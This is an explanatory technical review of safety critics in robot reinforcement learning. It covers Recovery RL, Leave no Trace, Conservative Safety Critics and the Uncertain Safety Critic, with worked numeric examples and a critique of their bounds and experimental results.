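*Failure-Aware RL* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) also uses on-policy learning but trains the task policy on the recovery action itself, without relabelling. In three tasks on a real robot arm, the method reduced failures that required human intervention by 73.1% on average. The task policy had already learned from demonstrations, which may have kept it from repeatedly proposing the same bad action.

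### Staging collisions in advance

The critic needs examples of failure to learn to recognise danger, so Thananjeyan and colleagues caused failures deliberately. In the navigation tasks, they started the robot at random positions and steered it into the nearest obstacle. In the tasks with blocks, a simple controller moved a gripper towards the target block, and random noise near the block made the gripper likely to topple something. The data did not have to show the robot completing its task.

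| Task | Violation | Recorded steps | Steps with a violation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Navigation 1 | hitting an obstacle or boundary | 8,000 | 455 |
| Navigation 2 | hitting an obstacle or boundary | 8,000 | 778 |
| Maze | hitting a wall | 10,000 | 1,163 |
| Maze with camera images | hitting a wall | 20,000 | 3,466 |
| Object extraction | tilting a block by at least 15° | 20,000 | 363 |
| Object extraction with a moving arm | tilting a block or touching the arm | 20,000 | 896 |
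| Surgical robot | touching an obstacle | 6,000 | 649 |

Staged collisions are less dangerous than accidents during learning because a person can supervise them, but they still have to happen in the environment where the robot will work. To reduce this requirement, Luo, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *MESA*, trained a critic on data from many simulated environments with different dynamics, in a way that let it adapt to a new one after a few updates. The new environment had to supply only a tenth to a hundredth as much data as the training environments. In simulation, this cut violations by up to half compared with earlier methods.

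### Two kinds of recovery policy

Thananjeyan and colleagues tried two recovery policies. The model-free one is a network trained to output a single action with the lowest possible critic estimate. The model-based one uses MPC to minimize the sum of the critic's estimates along a predicted sequence.

Suppose that the critic underestimates the danger of swerving towards a post:

| Action | Estimate now | One step later | Two steps later | Total |
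| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Swerve | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 1.22 |
| Brake | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

The model-free policy would learn to swerve, because swerving has the lowest immediate estimate, 0.02. The model-based policy would brake. Thananjeyan and colleagues suspect that model-based recovery did much better in their experiments with blocks because it tolerates errors in the critic in this way. In the four navigation tasks, both versions beat the earlier methods.

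### Successes per violation

The experiments compared Recovery RL with five earlier safe-learning methods, including SQRL, and with a robot that ignored safety. Each method had ten runs on each of the six simulated tasks, and every violation ended the episode. The score was

(successes + 1) / (violations + 1)

Recovery RL's score was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method.

The physical test used the da Vinci Research Kit, a surgical robot for research. The robot had to learn from overhead images of 48 by 64 pixels to bring the tip of its arm within 2 mm of a target without touching 3D-printed obstacles. Recovery RL scored three times as high as the next best method, but each method was run only three times, and the only alternatives tested were a Lagrange multiplier method and learning without any safety measure.

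A single ratio can conceal large differences:

| Successes | Violations | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 50 | 99 | 0.51 |
| 100 | 9 | 10.1 |
| 1,000 | 99 | 10.0 |
| 500 | 1 | 250.5 |
| 500 | 0 | 501 |

A robot that never moves scores higher than one that succeeds 50 times and crashes 99 times. One of the two robots with scores of about 10 has eleven times as many crashes as the other. When violations are rare, as they were for Recovery RL in the first two navigation tasks, one more violation can halve the score. The score also leaves out the staged violations.

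Thananjeyan and colleagues also report successes and violations separately, and these counts support the method. Recovery RL succeeded about as often as the next best method, or more often, in every simulated task except object extraction with a moving arm. It was also among the methods with the fewest violations on every task.

The comparison is less conclusive about SQRL. Thananjeyan and colleagues tuned the critic's discount factor and threshold for Recovery RL, then used the same values for the other methods. Their version of SQRL also learned about danger from the staged collisions, whereas the original trains on an easier task first.

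In ablations on the object extraction task, Recovery RL's performance fell sharply without pre-training on the staged data. Freezing the critic and the recovery policy after pre-training did much less harm. The method still worked well with 1,000 recorded steps instead of 20,000, but got significantly worse with fewer. If the 1,000 steps had the same mix as the full dataset, only about 18 of them contained a violation. This is encouraging for real robots, although one task with a few blocks is little evidence of how many examples a more varied environment would require.

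### Late warnings and missed warnings

A violation can happen because the critic missed the danger or because the recovery policy could not prevent it. Thananjeyan and colleagues therefore counted how often recovery was already active when a violation occurred:

| Task | Model-free recovery | Model-based recovery |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maze | 83% | 86% |
| Maze with camera images | 72% | 58% |
| Object extraction | 95% | 98% |
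| Object extraction with a moving arm | 55% | 27% |
| Surgical robot | 0% | not tested |

In the mazes and in ordinary object extraction, the critic had usually flagged the danger, so detection was not the main weakness. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that if a recovery policy is hard to learn, a robot could call a human supervisor when the critic flags danger.

However, the count includes late warnings as failures of recovery. In the maze, the discount factor was so low that the critic would allow an action leading to a certain collision three steps later. Recovery would then start on the next step, too late to prevent the collision. Some of the 83% and 86% may be cases like this, in which a supervisor could not have helped either.

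On the surgical robot, recovery was never active when a violation occurred. The critic had rated every one of those actions as safe, so it would not have alerted a supervisor either. It also failed to warn of many violations in the task where the obstacle was a moving arm. Detection was weakest in these two settings, and physical robots and moving obstacles are both common in practical collision avoidance.

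In *SEVI*, Shithil and Liu (2026) tested how much detection matters by changing the critic and keeping the recovery policy the same. A real robot arm learned to plug in a USB connector, with three three-hour sessions for each method. An SQRL-style critic, which triggered recovery when the estimated risk was high, allowed an average of 35 unsafe events per session. Their own critic, which also triggered recovery when its model uncertainty showed too little evidence for its estimate, allowed 15. The finished policy succeeded in 83% of attempts with their critic and 68% with the SQRL-style one. With the uncertainty trigger switched off, their critic allowed 32 unsafe events, so most of the reduction came from that trigger.

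### Returning to the start: Leave no Trace

*Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017), an earlier method with two policies, treats an action as safe if the robot can undo it. It trains a forward policy to do a task and a reset policy to return to the starting state. The reset policy's critic estimates how well a reset would go after a proposed action. If the reward is 1 for a successful reset and 0 otherwise, this estimate is the probability of success. When the estimate falls below a threshold, the reset policy takes over. If the reset policy fails a set number of times, a person has to reset the robot.

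In a simulated task of pushing a puck, this approach eventually earned as much reward as ordinary training and needed half as many manual resets. With a simulated two-legged runner on a cliff, it earned more reward than ordinary training and needed about a tenth as many resets. The method used an ensemble of 20 critics by default. With only one critic, it failed to learn the puck task and still required many manual resets.

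Reversibility can be too strict a standard. A robot that goes through a one-way door has not hit anything, but it cannot return to the start, so a reset policy would try to prevent the passage. Recovery RL would allow it, because its recovery policy only has to reach a nearby safe state. However, Leave no Trace needs no list of failures, so it can learn to avoid pushing a puck out of reach even if nobody has labelled that as unsafe.

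SQRL, which Eysenbach helped develop in *Learning to be Safe*, dropped the reset policy and relied on filtering. Recovery RL brought back a second policy, but this one only has to leave danger, which is easier than resetting.

### A robot arm that changes controllers

A safety critic can also switch between a learned policy and a conventional controller. *Learning Fast, Tool-aware Collision Avoidance for Collaborative Robots* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) does this with a six-joint arm. The arm normally uses inverse kinematics, a calculation of the joint angles that put its tool at the target. This is precise but does not avoid obstacles. When the critic's estimate exceeds 0.8, a learned avoidance policy takes direct control until the estimate falls again.

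The critic learned in simulation from the conventional controller's behaviour, so a high estimate means that this controller would probably cause a collision. The avoidance policy might still avoid it, which makes a threshold as high as 0.8 more reasonable than it would be in Recovery RL.

The system has separate estimates for the arm and the tool, and it uses the higher estimate. The user enters the tool's size and chooses whether the tool may touch things. For example, the user could allow contact while a gripper picks up an object, but not while it carries the object past a person.

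On the real arm, each control update took about 6 milliseconds on average. The tool stayed within about 0.01 mm of its target in open space, whereas the learned policy alone was much less accurate. Lee and colleagues then simulated an obstacle moving towards the arm's path and compared their system with two conventional methods. A potential field steers the arm as if obstacles repelled it, and the MPC method compares 4,000 random motions. The table shows the share of 50 trials that ended in a collision:

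| Method | Stationary obstacle | 0.2 m/s | 0.4 m/s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Critic with learned avoidance | 0% | 6% | 36% |
| Potential field with learned perception | 4% | 8% | 38% |
| MPC with learned perception | 0% | 16% | 65% |
| Potential field with exact obstacle data | 0% | 2% | 18% |
| MPC with exact obstacle data | 0% | 6% | 56% |

With moving obstacles, the learned system clearly beat MPC but was hardly better than a potential field with learned perception. At 0.4 m/s, it collided in 36% of trials and the potential field in 38%, a difference of one collision in 50 trials. The simulation also paused while each method calculated its next move, so slow computation was not a disadvantage. Giving the potential field exact obstacle data cut its collision rate at that speed from 38% to 18%, which suggests that better perception could prevent many of the remaining collisions.

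## Overestimating danger on purpose: Conservative Safety Critics

Whenever Recovery RL's surgical robot touched an obstacle, its critic had rated the action as safe. In a filter, underestimating danger is worse than overestimating it, because an underestimate can let a harmful action through, while an overestimate only makes the robot pick another action and perhaps lose some time. Bharadhwaj and colleagues therefore train a critic that deliberately overestimates the probability of failure, a method they call Conservative Safety Critics (CSC). CSC trains this critic while the robot learns its actual task, whereas SQRL first has the robot practise on an easier one.

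### Why critics underestimate danger

A critic can be too optimistic about the actions a robot chooses even if its estimates for each action are right on average. Suppose that two actions each have a true risk of 0.10, and that the critic independently estimates each at either 0.05 or 0.15 with equal probability. If the robot takes the action with the lower estimate, that estimate is 0.05 in three cases out of four and 0.15 in the fourth, which averages 0.075, below the true risk.

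Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trace the underestimation of safety costs to this effect. The low estimate then becomes a training target for the previous step, so the error spreads to earlier states. They add that a reward critic can be useful even if all its values are wrong, as long as it ranks the actions correctly. A safety critic's estimates need to be more accurate because the algorithm compares them with a fixed limit.

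*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) compared critics' cost estimates with the average cost over 1,000 episodes for two established methods, Achiam and colleagues' constrained algorithm and Stooke and colleagues' damped Lagrange multiplier. Both methods consistently underestimated the cost during training in several environments. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) still attributes the poor safety record of most off-policy methods to underestimated cost.

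### What the training loss raises and lowers

CSC trains its critic to minimise

loss = α × (D − P) + ½ × E

P is the critic's average estimate for the actions the current policy would choose in the recorded states. D is its average estimate for the actions the robot took there. E is the usual error, the average squared difference between the estimates and their Bellman targets. Minimising the loss raises the estimates for the policy's actions, lowers them for the recorded actions, and keeps both close to the targets. The designer sets the strength of the first two effects with α.

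If the policy acts just as the robot did in the records, P and D cancel and the critic learns as usual. The estimates rise for actions that the policy chooses more often than the robot did, which are the actions with too little evidence.

In the doorway, suppose that the robot drove fast in 10% of the recorded passages and that its policy has since shifted to driving fast in 20%. The Bellman targets are the true risks, and α is 0.05. If the critic stores a separate value for each action, the loss is lowest at

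Q = target + α × (policy's share / recorded share − 1)

One update then gives these estimates:

| Action | Recorded share | Policy's share | Target | New estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast | 10% | 20% | 0.20 | 0.20 + 0.05 × (2 − 1) = 0.25 |
| Slow | 90% | 80% | 0.01 | 0.01 + 0.05 × (0.889 − 1) = 0.004 |

The critic now estimates the policy's average risk at 0.054, above the true value of 0.048. The average is too high because the critic overestimates the risk of driving fast. It still estimates the risk of driving slowly at less than half the true value.

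### Conservative Q-learning with the sign reversed

The loss comes from *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020). In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed dataset. A reward critic may overrate actions that are rare in the data, and the policy then learns to prefer them. The agent cannot try these actions, so it gets no new experience to correct the mistake. Conservative Q-learning adds α × (P − D) to the loss, which lowers the estimated reward of the policy's actions. CSC uses D − P because a high value in a safety critic means danger. Both methods make actions with little support in the data look worse.

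Kumar and colleagues prove that with P alone and a large enough α, the estimate is cautious for every action in the recorded states. Adding D makes the critic less pessimistic overall, but the guarantee then covers only the policy's average. They warn that the critic may err in the opposite direction on actions common in the data, as it does for driving slowly in the example.

Such an error in a reward critic makes familiar actions look somewhat too good, but in a safety critic it makes them look too safe, and the filter checks each action's estimate rather than an average. With the α of 0.5 that Bharadhwaj and colleagues used, driving slowly would get a value of −0.046, which is impossible for a probability and passes any threshold of zero or more. A real network would not reproduce these numbers exactly, because it shares its weights among all states and actions.

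### A hundred tries and a moving threshold

CSC filters actions much as SQRL does. The policy samples up to 100 actions, one at a time, until one has an estimated risk of at most ε. If none does, CSC falls back to the least risky sample, as SQRL does.

SQRL's threshold stays fixed, whereas CSC recalculates its own after each round of training:

ε = (1 − γ) × (χ − observed failure rate)

The designer sets χ, the acceptable probability of failure per episode. The observed failure rate is the share of episodes in the previous round that ended in failure. With γ = 0.99 and χ = 0.03, the threshold takes these values:

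| Failures in the previous round | Threshold |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 0.0003 |
| 1% | 0.0002 |
| 3% | 0 |
| 10% | −0.0007 |

In the first round there are no earlier failures to count, so the program sets the observed rate equal to χ and the threshold starts at zero. Once failures exceed 3%, the threshold is negative. No valid probability can fall below it, so the robot takes the least risky action it has sampled.

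Even 0.0003 is a very strict limit, since driving slowly through the doorway has a risk of 0.01, more than thirty times as much. The robot may therefore choose most of its actions by the fallback rule. The paper also describes a version in which the robot always draws 100 samples and takes the action with the lowest estimate among those that pass, or among all 100 if none pass. Both cases select the action with the lowest estimate overall, so the threshold would not affect the robot's behaviour in this version. Choosing the lowest of 100 noisy estimates also favours actions whose danger the critic underestimates, and the deliberate overestimate has to make up for that.

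The threshold is so low because the theory behind it concerns a different quantity, the safety advantage, which is an action's risk minus the policy's average risk in the same state. The new policy's failure rate is approximately the old policy's failure rate plus the new policy's average advantage divided by 1 − γ. To keep this sum below χ, the average advantage must be at most ε. CSC applies the same limit to the risk itself, which is stricter because the policy's average risk cannot be negative. In the doorway, where the average risk is 0.048, driving slowly has an advantage of 0.01 − 0.048 = −0.038. This is well below the limit of 0.0003, but CSC compares the limit with the action's risk of 0.01, which exceeds it.

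The policy learns from fresh episodes, and a Lagrange multiplier sets the penalty for failure. CSC also limits how far each update may change the policy, measured by the KL divergence, which is zero when two policies choose actions with the same probabilities and grows as they differ. With the limit δ = 0.01 that Bharadhwaj and colleagues used, a doorway policy that drives fast in 10% of passages can raise that share to just under 15% in one update. The program shrinks any update that is too large and leaves the policy unchanged if the update is still too large after 20 attempts.

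### Testing the bound on failures

Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every updated policy satisfies

failure probability ≤ χ + ζ − Δ / (1 − γ) + √(2δ) × γ × ε_C / (1 − γ)²

Here ζ is the error from measuring the failure rate on a limited number of episodes. Δ is the amount by which the critic overestimates the new policy's average safety advantage. ε_C is the size of the new policy's average advantage in the state where it is largest. The last term is needed because a changed policy also visits different states.

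With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and χ = 0.03, the bound becomes

failure probability ≤ 0.03 + ζ − 100 × Δ + 1,400 × ε_C

If the doorway policy goes from 10% to just under 15% fast passages, its risk rises by 0.009. The last term is then 12.6, which is useless as a limit on a probability because probabilities never exceed 1. For this term to add at most one percentage point, ε_C would have to be 0.000007 or less. A smaller policy-change limit δ would shrink the factor of 1,400, but reducing it to 1 would require a δ of about 0.000000005, and the policy would hardly learn anything.

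The overestimate Δ could also cancel the last term, but it would have to be 14 times ε_C, or 0.126 in this example. If the records come from the previous policy and α is 0.5, the update formula gives a Δ of only 0.0125, about a tenth of that. In a longer task, overestimates from later steps would add to Δ.

A designer cannot know ε_C before the update, so Bharadhwaj and colleagues substitute its largest conceivable value, 2. The overestimate must then exceed

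2 × √(2δ) × γ / (1 − γ) = 28

even without sampling error. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so the average advantage lies between −1 and 1, and nobody can overestimate it by more than 2. With the settings from the experiments, the condition that is supposed to guarantee a failure rate below χ can never hold.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues acknowledge that increasing α further can make the critic overestimate every risk so much that no action passes the filter and the robot stops. They therefore cap the filter at 100 tries and accept that this breaks the guarantee early in training, when the critic is still inaccurate. They report that failures stayed within the limit for most of training, which is a good result, but an experimental one that doesn't come from the theorem.

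The paper also proves a bound on how far the policy's reward can fall below the best possible reward. The safety constraint adds a term to this bound that shrinks as training goes on, but with the same settings the term's constant can be as high as about 5,600. The proof also assumes that the Lagrange multiplier only falls, whereas a multiplier normally rises when failures exceed the budget.

### Failures that grow with the square root of experience

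Another theorem bounds the total number of failures. If the designer lowers χ in proportion to 1/√t, where t counts the rounds of training, the total grows at most in proportion to the square root of the robot's experience.

Suppose that each round is one episode and that χ = 0.3/√t. The allowed failures add up as follows:

| Episodes | Allowed failures in total | Average rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
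| 100 | 5.6 | 5.6% |
| 10,000 | 59.6 | 0.6% |

Under the shrinking limit, a hundred times as many episodes bring only about eleven times as many failures. A constant χ of 0.03 would allow 300 failures over 10,000 episodes. Failures become steadily rarer as the limit shrinks, although their total can keep growing indefinitely.

The proof needs the overestimate to cancel the policy-change term at every update, but this condition fails with the experimental settings. The bound also grows with the square root of the number of states times the number of actions. A robot with continuous positions and speeds has infinitely many of both, so the bound gives no figure for the tasks in the paper. The main experiments kept χ constant and did not test the claim directly.

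### Five simulated tasks

Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested CSC in five simulations, with episodes of 500 steps and four runs per method:

| Task | Failure |
| --- | --- |
| Steering a point to a goal | spending 25 steps in traps |
| Driving a car to a goal | spending 25 steps in traps |
| Pushing an upright block with a robot arm | toppling the block |
| Pushing a block within a marked area | pushing the block out of the area |
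| Walking with Laikago, a four-legged robot | falling over |

The two navigation tasks are the closest to collision avoidance. However, the robot can pass through a trap unaffected as long as it spends fewer than 25 steps in traps during the episode, whereas hitting a wall even once is a failure. Walking was so difficult that every method started from a controller that could already stand.

"Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration" compared CSC with ordinary reinforcement learning, the same algorithm with a penalty of 10 per failure, Achiam and colleagues' constrained algorithm, and an ensemble safety critic of 20 networks, adapted from Leave no Trace. CSC had up to 50% fewer failures than the earlier safe-learning methods and earned similar or higher rewards. The constrained algorithm and the ensemble also eventually got close to zero failures, but CSC did so much sooner.

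A lower χ reduced failures but slowed learning of the task. Quite a few failures remained even with χ = 0, which Bharadhwaj and colleagues attribute mainly to the critic's errors early in training, when it had been trained on too few failures to identify danger. The average failure rate fell below the chosen limit after about 500 episodes, or up to 250,000 steps. In the car task, they also gave each method 1,000 recorded steps that someone had labelled as inside or outside a trap. This helped every method, CSC most of all, so a little labelled data can substitute for some early failures.

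It is less clear how much of the improvement came from overestimating danger. Bharadhwaj and colleagues tried α at 0.05, 0.5 and 5 and found nearly the same performance, although the highest value gives overestimation a hundred times the weight that the lowest does. Their comparisons don't include CSC with α set to zero, which would remove the conservatism but keep the filter, the multiplier and the limit on policy change. Those other parts may account for much of the benefit.

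Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026), in *Safe But Not Sorry*, later compared a conservative critic with a plain safety critic on six simulated tasks. The conservative critic had a lower average safety cost on only two of them. They built both critics into a different learning algorithm from the one in the original experiment, so this is not a replication, and the results varied widely between runs. Still, the results suggest that overestimating danger does not reliably reduce it. They mainly object that CSC also exaggerates the danger of harmless actions, and they propose concentrating the caution where the critic is uncertain.

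### One conservative critic or several ordinary ones

An ensemble offers another way to overestimate danger. Wu and colleagues train several cost critics and use their mean plus k times their spread. Eysenbach and colleagues tried three rules in Leave no Trace, which hand control to the reset policy if any critic objects, if the mean is too low, or only if all the critics object. Trusting the most pessimistic critic corresponds to using the highest estimate of risk. Applied to the five networks from the first section, these rules give:

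| Rule | Familiar open doorway | First glass door |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Mean plus half the spread | 0.053 | 0.51 |
| Highest estimate | 0.06 | 0.85 |

Both cautious rules add a lot to the estimated risk of the glass door and almost nothing to that of the open doorway. On Eysenbach and colleagues' continuous control tasks, all three rules led to similar numbers of manual resets and similar rewards. Eysenbach and colleagues suggest that the ensemble helps mainly because its predictions in new states are less biased. In a small grid world, however, the agent explored efficiently only with the most optimistic rule.

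CSC needs one network instead of 20, so it is simpler and takes less compute to run. But its loss compares the policy's actions with the recorded actions in states the robot has already visited, so it raises the estimated risk of unusual actions in familiar places and has no direct effect on unfamiliar places. If the robot encounters a glass door for the first time, nothing in the loss makes the critic cautious about it, whereas the networks in an ensemble might disagree.

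In a third approach, Gao and colleagues store recent unsafe states and add a penalty to any state that resembles them. The penalty increases when the critic has been underestimating danger and decreases when it has been overestimating. In their experiments, this significantly reduced violations while keeping rewards comparable to those of earlier methods. Because the penalty depends on resemblance to a past failure, it would not protect a robot from a new kind of obstacle.

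Some later work uses ensembles instead. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025), a paper on offline learning, argues that conservative Q-learning reduces underestimation but produces worse policies, and instead uses the mean of the ensemble's estimates plus a multiple of their spread. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains four cost critics and uses the higher of two randomly chosen estimates as the training target, so that a single low estimate is less likely to make an action look safe. The paper presents this as a heuristic.

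Ensembles also reduce reward because, as Wu and colleagues point out, any overestimate of cost rules out some safe policies. In their method, the networks' predictions grow closer as data accumulate around the current policy, so the safety margin shrinks and the robot can use more of the permitted risk. CSC's margin shrinks because P and D cancel once the policy stops changing and its own actions fill the records, whether or not the critic's estimates have become accurate.

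## Caution only where the critic is uncertain: the Uncertain Safety Critic

Bethell and colleagues argue that the conservative loss makes robots too cautious because it raises the estimated cost over large areas, including safe ones, and so blurs the edges of real hazards. Their Uncertain Safety Critic (USC) is meant to overestimate cost mainly where it has little evidence. It estimates the discounted total of future safety costs instead of a probability of failure, so a light scrape can count for less than a hard crash.

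### Why a flat estimate gives the policy no direction

USC trains its policy with DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), an off-policy actor-critic method whose policy outputs one definite action in each state. Apart from a term that keeps the policy close to its previous version, each update moves that action in the direction that increases

Q_reward(s, a) − λ × Q_cost(s, a)

where λ is the Lagrange multiplier. Only the slopes of the two critics matter here, meaning how much each estimate changes when the action changes slightly.

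Suppose that a robot can pass a post at four distances and that λ is 1. One critic is accurate, another adds 0.5 to every estimate, and a third gives a high but nearly flat estimate:

| Distance | Reward | Accurate cost | Raised by 0.5 | Nearly flat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 m | 10.0 | 0.80 | 1.30 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 m | 9.9 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| 0.6 m | 9.8 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| 0.7 m | 9.7 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
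| **Best distance** | | **0.6 m** | **0.6 m** | **0.4 m** |

The flat critic overestimates the cost at every distance, yet it leads the policy to pass as close to the post as possible. Moving away loses 0.1 of reward per step and appears to save at most 0.02 of cost. The policy would move away only if the multiplier rose above 5.

Adding the same amount to every cost estimate leaves the policy's direction unchanged but affects the action filter. If a proposed action's estimated cost exceeds USC's tolerance of 0.3, the filter creates several variants by adding random noise and executes the one with the lowest estimated cost. The robot may pass at 0.6 or 0.7 m with the accurate critic, but the raised critic puts every distance above the tolerance, so the filter always selects actions by estimated cost, without regard to reward.

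### An uncertainty score for each sample

To decide where to be cautious, USC computes a score for every recorded step in a training batch of 64. It needs neither an ensemble nor dropout. The score is

u = gᵀ (g₁g₁ᵀ + … + g₆₄g₆₄ᵀ + δI)⁻¹ g

Here g lists how much the critic's output for this sample would change if each of the network's weights changed slightly. The sum in brackets combines the same information for the whole batch, and the small term δI ensures that the inverse exists. The score is high when the estimate depends on weights that few other samples help to determine.

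If the critic is a table with one entry per state-action pair, a pair's score is almost exactly 1/n, where n is the number of times the pair occurs in the batch. A pair that occurs once scores about 1, and one that occurs ten times scores about 0.1. The score therefore extends the idea of a visit count to neural networks.

The score has two weaknesses as a measure of unfamiliarity. It compares a sample with only 64 others, although the replay buffer holds up to 200,000. Also, the network in these experiments, with two hidden layers of 256 units, has more than 65,000 weights. It can usually fit each of so few samples separately, and the exact formula then gives nearly all of them a score close to 1. An approximation to the matrix could behave differently. But Bethell and colleagues report that the critic's errors grew almost steadily with its estimated uncertainty, so their program apparently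 distinguished the samples better than this argument suggests.

USC turns the score into a weight:

w = log(1 + u) × (2 if the estimated cost is above the batch average, otherwise 1)

In the table example, this gives:

| Sample | Low estimated cost | High estimated cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Occurs ten times (u = 0.1) | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Occurs once (u = 1) | 0.69 | 1.39 |

A rare, costly sample has almost fifteen times the weight of a common, cheap one.

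### The weighted penalty and a puzzling sign

The critic minimises

loss = ½ × (Q(s, a) − target)² + ½ × w × (log Σ exp z(s, a′) − z(s, a))

The first part is the usual squared error against the Bellman target. In the second part, z is the estimated cost minus the batch average, divided by the batch's standard deviation. The sum runs over random actions a′, and its logarithm acts as a soft maximum. For z-values of −1, 0 and 3, the result is 3.07, just above the largest value.

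Bethell and colleagues write that their penalty grows when the random alternatives look safer than the recorded action, but in the printed formula it shrinks. Minimising it therefore lowers the estimates for random actions and raises the estimate for the recorded action, whereas Bharadhwaj and colleagues raise the estimates for the policy's actions and lower those for recorded ones. The signs may be a misprint, though the extended abstract prints the same ones. If the program follows the formula, untried actions look safer than they should, so the filter could select them.

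They also prove a theorem that supports drawing the alternatives at random from all possible actions. A policy that avoids danger rarely proposes dangerous actions, so random draws should include more of them and make the penalty larger. But the guarantee subtracts the logarithm of the number of draws. With 64 draws, it is vacuous unless the estimated costs of dangerous actions are more than 4.2 standard deviations above the lowest possible estimate.

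### Filling gaps from neighbouring samples

A penalty on uncertain actions does nothing to reduce the uncertainty, so USC adds a refinement step. After each update, it selects the most uncertain samples in the batch and finds their nearest neighbours among the recorded states and actions. It then trains the critic towards a weighted average of the neighbours' costs:

new target = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_K c_K

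The weights add up to 1, and each is inversely proportional to the neighbour's distance. An extra penalty discourages large departures from the critic's previous predictions.

This averaging works where cost changes gradually, but it can mislead at the edge of an obstacle. Suppose a sample lies just inside a hazard, where contact costs 0.2. Two neighbours lie outside, 4 cm and 8 cm away, with no cost, and a third lies inside, 8 cm away, with a cost of 0.2. The weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, so the new target is 0.05, a quarter of the cost of contact. The error can be larger for a thin post, because all the nearest samples may be safe passages to its left and right, and their average cost is zero even though driving between them means hitting the post.

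The formula also averages the costs recorded at single steps, while the critic is supposed to estimate all future cost. With a discount factor of 0.95, a robot five steps from an unavoidable contact should have an estimate of about 0.15. In neighbouring states the robot has not touched anything yet, so the recorded costs are zero and the refinement lowers the estimate, which would weaken early warnings. The limit on departures from earlier predictions makes each error smaller, but the refinement runs again after every update.

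### Safety Gymnasium

Four of the six test tasks come from *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used simulator. Its robots range from a simple point to a four-legged walker, and its tasks include driving to a goal, pressing the right button and pushing a box. Obstacles include pillars, fragile vases, moving objects and "hazards", which are areas where the robot incurs a cost. A robot can drive across a hazard and continue, so the cost measures exposure to danger more than crashes.

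Over-caution is common in this simulator even without conservative critics. Ji and colleagues trained eight constrained methods on CarButton1, in which a car must press the right button among hazards. None earned more than 8% of an unconstrained method's reward, and six still exceeded the cost limit.

Bethell and colleagues used CarButton1, the more crowded CarButton2, and two tasks in which the car drives to a goal past 9 hazards (CarGoal1) or 20 (CarGoal2). They changed the rules so that an episode ends at the first goal or correct button, whereas the standard goal task sets a new goal each time the car reaches one. Each contact counts as 0.2 against their budget of 5, which allows 25 contacts per episode. Because of these changes, their figures are not comparable with other results on tasks of the same name.

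### What the 40% refers to

The table gives the average reward and cost per episode during training, over five runs:

| Task (budget) | No safety mechanism | Plain critic | Conservative critic | USC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CarGoal1 (1) | 6.57 / 1.05 | 6.60 / 1.02 | 6.56 / 1.03 | 6.55 / 0.96 |
| CarGoal2 (5) | 8.74 / 5.36 | 7.54 / 5.65 | 8.65 / 5.28 | 8.84 / 5.05 |
| CarButton1 (5) | 6.20 / 9.50 | 5.12 / 5.96 | 5.48 / 5.57 | 6.38 / 6.01 |
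| CarButton2 (5) | 7.51 / 10.30 | 2.48 / 4.04 | 6.45 / 6.49 | 7.69 / 6.32 |

The paper's main claim is that USC reduces safety violations by about 40% compared with an agent that has no safety mechanism. That figure applies to the two button tasks, where the reductions are 37% and 39%. In the goal tasks they are 9% and 6%. The conservative critic was slightly safer than USC in CarButton1, with a 41% reduction and a cost of 5.57 against USC's 6.01. USC also exceeded its budget in three of the four tasks.

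The evidence that USC earns higher reward is stronger. It earned more than the conservative critic in three tasks and about the same in the fourth. In CarButton2, its rewards also varied much less between runs. The plain critic was the most cautious in that task, although nothing in its training is designed to raise its estimates, so its over-caution must have another cause, such as poor cost estimates or a multiplier that rose too high.

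Removing the refinement step raised the cost in all six tasks, for example from 6.32 to 8.02 in CarButton2. In the sixth task, a simulated runner with a speed limit, removing it also reduced the reward from 6.64 to 3.76. So the step helped on average, despite its problems at edges. USC took up to twice as long to train as the other methods.

To test the claim about blurred edges, Bethell and colleagues compared each critic's map of estimated cost in CarGoal2 with the true map:

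| Error | Plain critic | Conservative critic | USC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slope of the cost | 0.58 | 1.95 | 0.10 |
| Contrast between safe and unsafe areas | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

The error in USC's slopes was 83% below the plain critic's and 95% below the conservative critic's, which is the strongest support for the method's central idea. However, the conservative critic was the most accurate about contrast. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that it raises costs uniformly, because adding a constant would not improve the contrast and flattening the map would reduce it. USC's better slopes made little practical difference in this task. Its cost was 5.05, against 5.28 for the conservative critic, and its reward was 8.84, against 8.65. Both differences are small relative to the variation between runs.

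### Training cost and deployment cost

Training cost covers the episodes in which the robot learns, and deployment cost covers the finished policy. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* points out that the two are the same for on-policy methods but can differ for off-policy ones.

Bethell and colleagues tested each finished policy in ten runs:

| Task | Measure | No safety mechanism | Plain critic | Conservative critic | USC |
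| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CarGoal1 | Cost | 3.1 | 4.8 | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| CarGoal2 | Cost | 41.8 | 31.2 | 27.0 | 20.2 |
| CarButton1 | Cost | 71.4 | 0 | 7.9 | 15.9 |
| | Success | 90% | 50% | 70% | 100% |
| CarButton2 | Cost | 31.3 | 0 | 14.1 | 13.6 |
| | Success | 100% | 0% | 80% | 100% |

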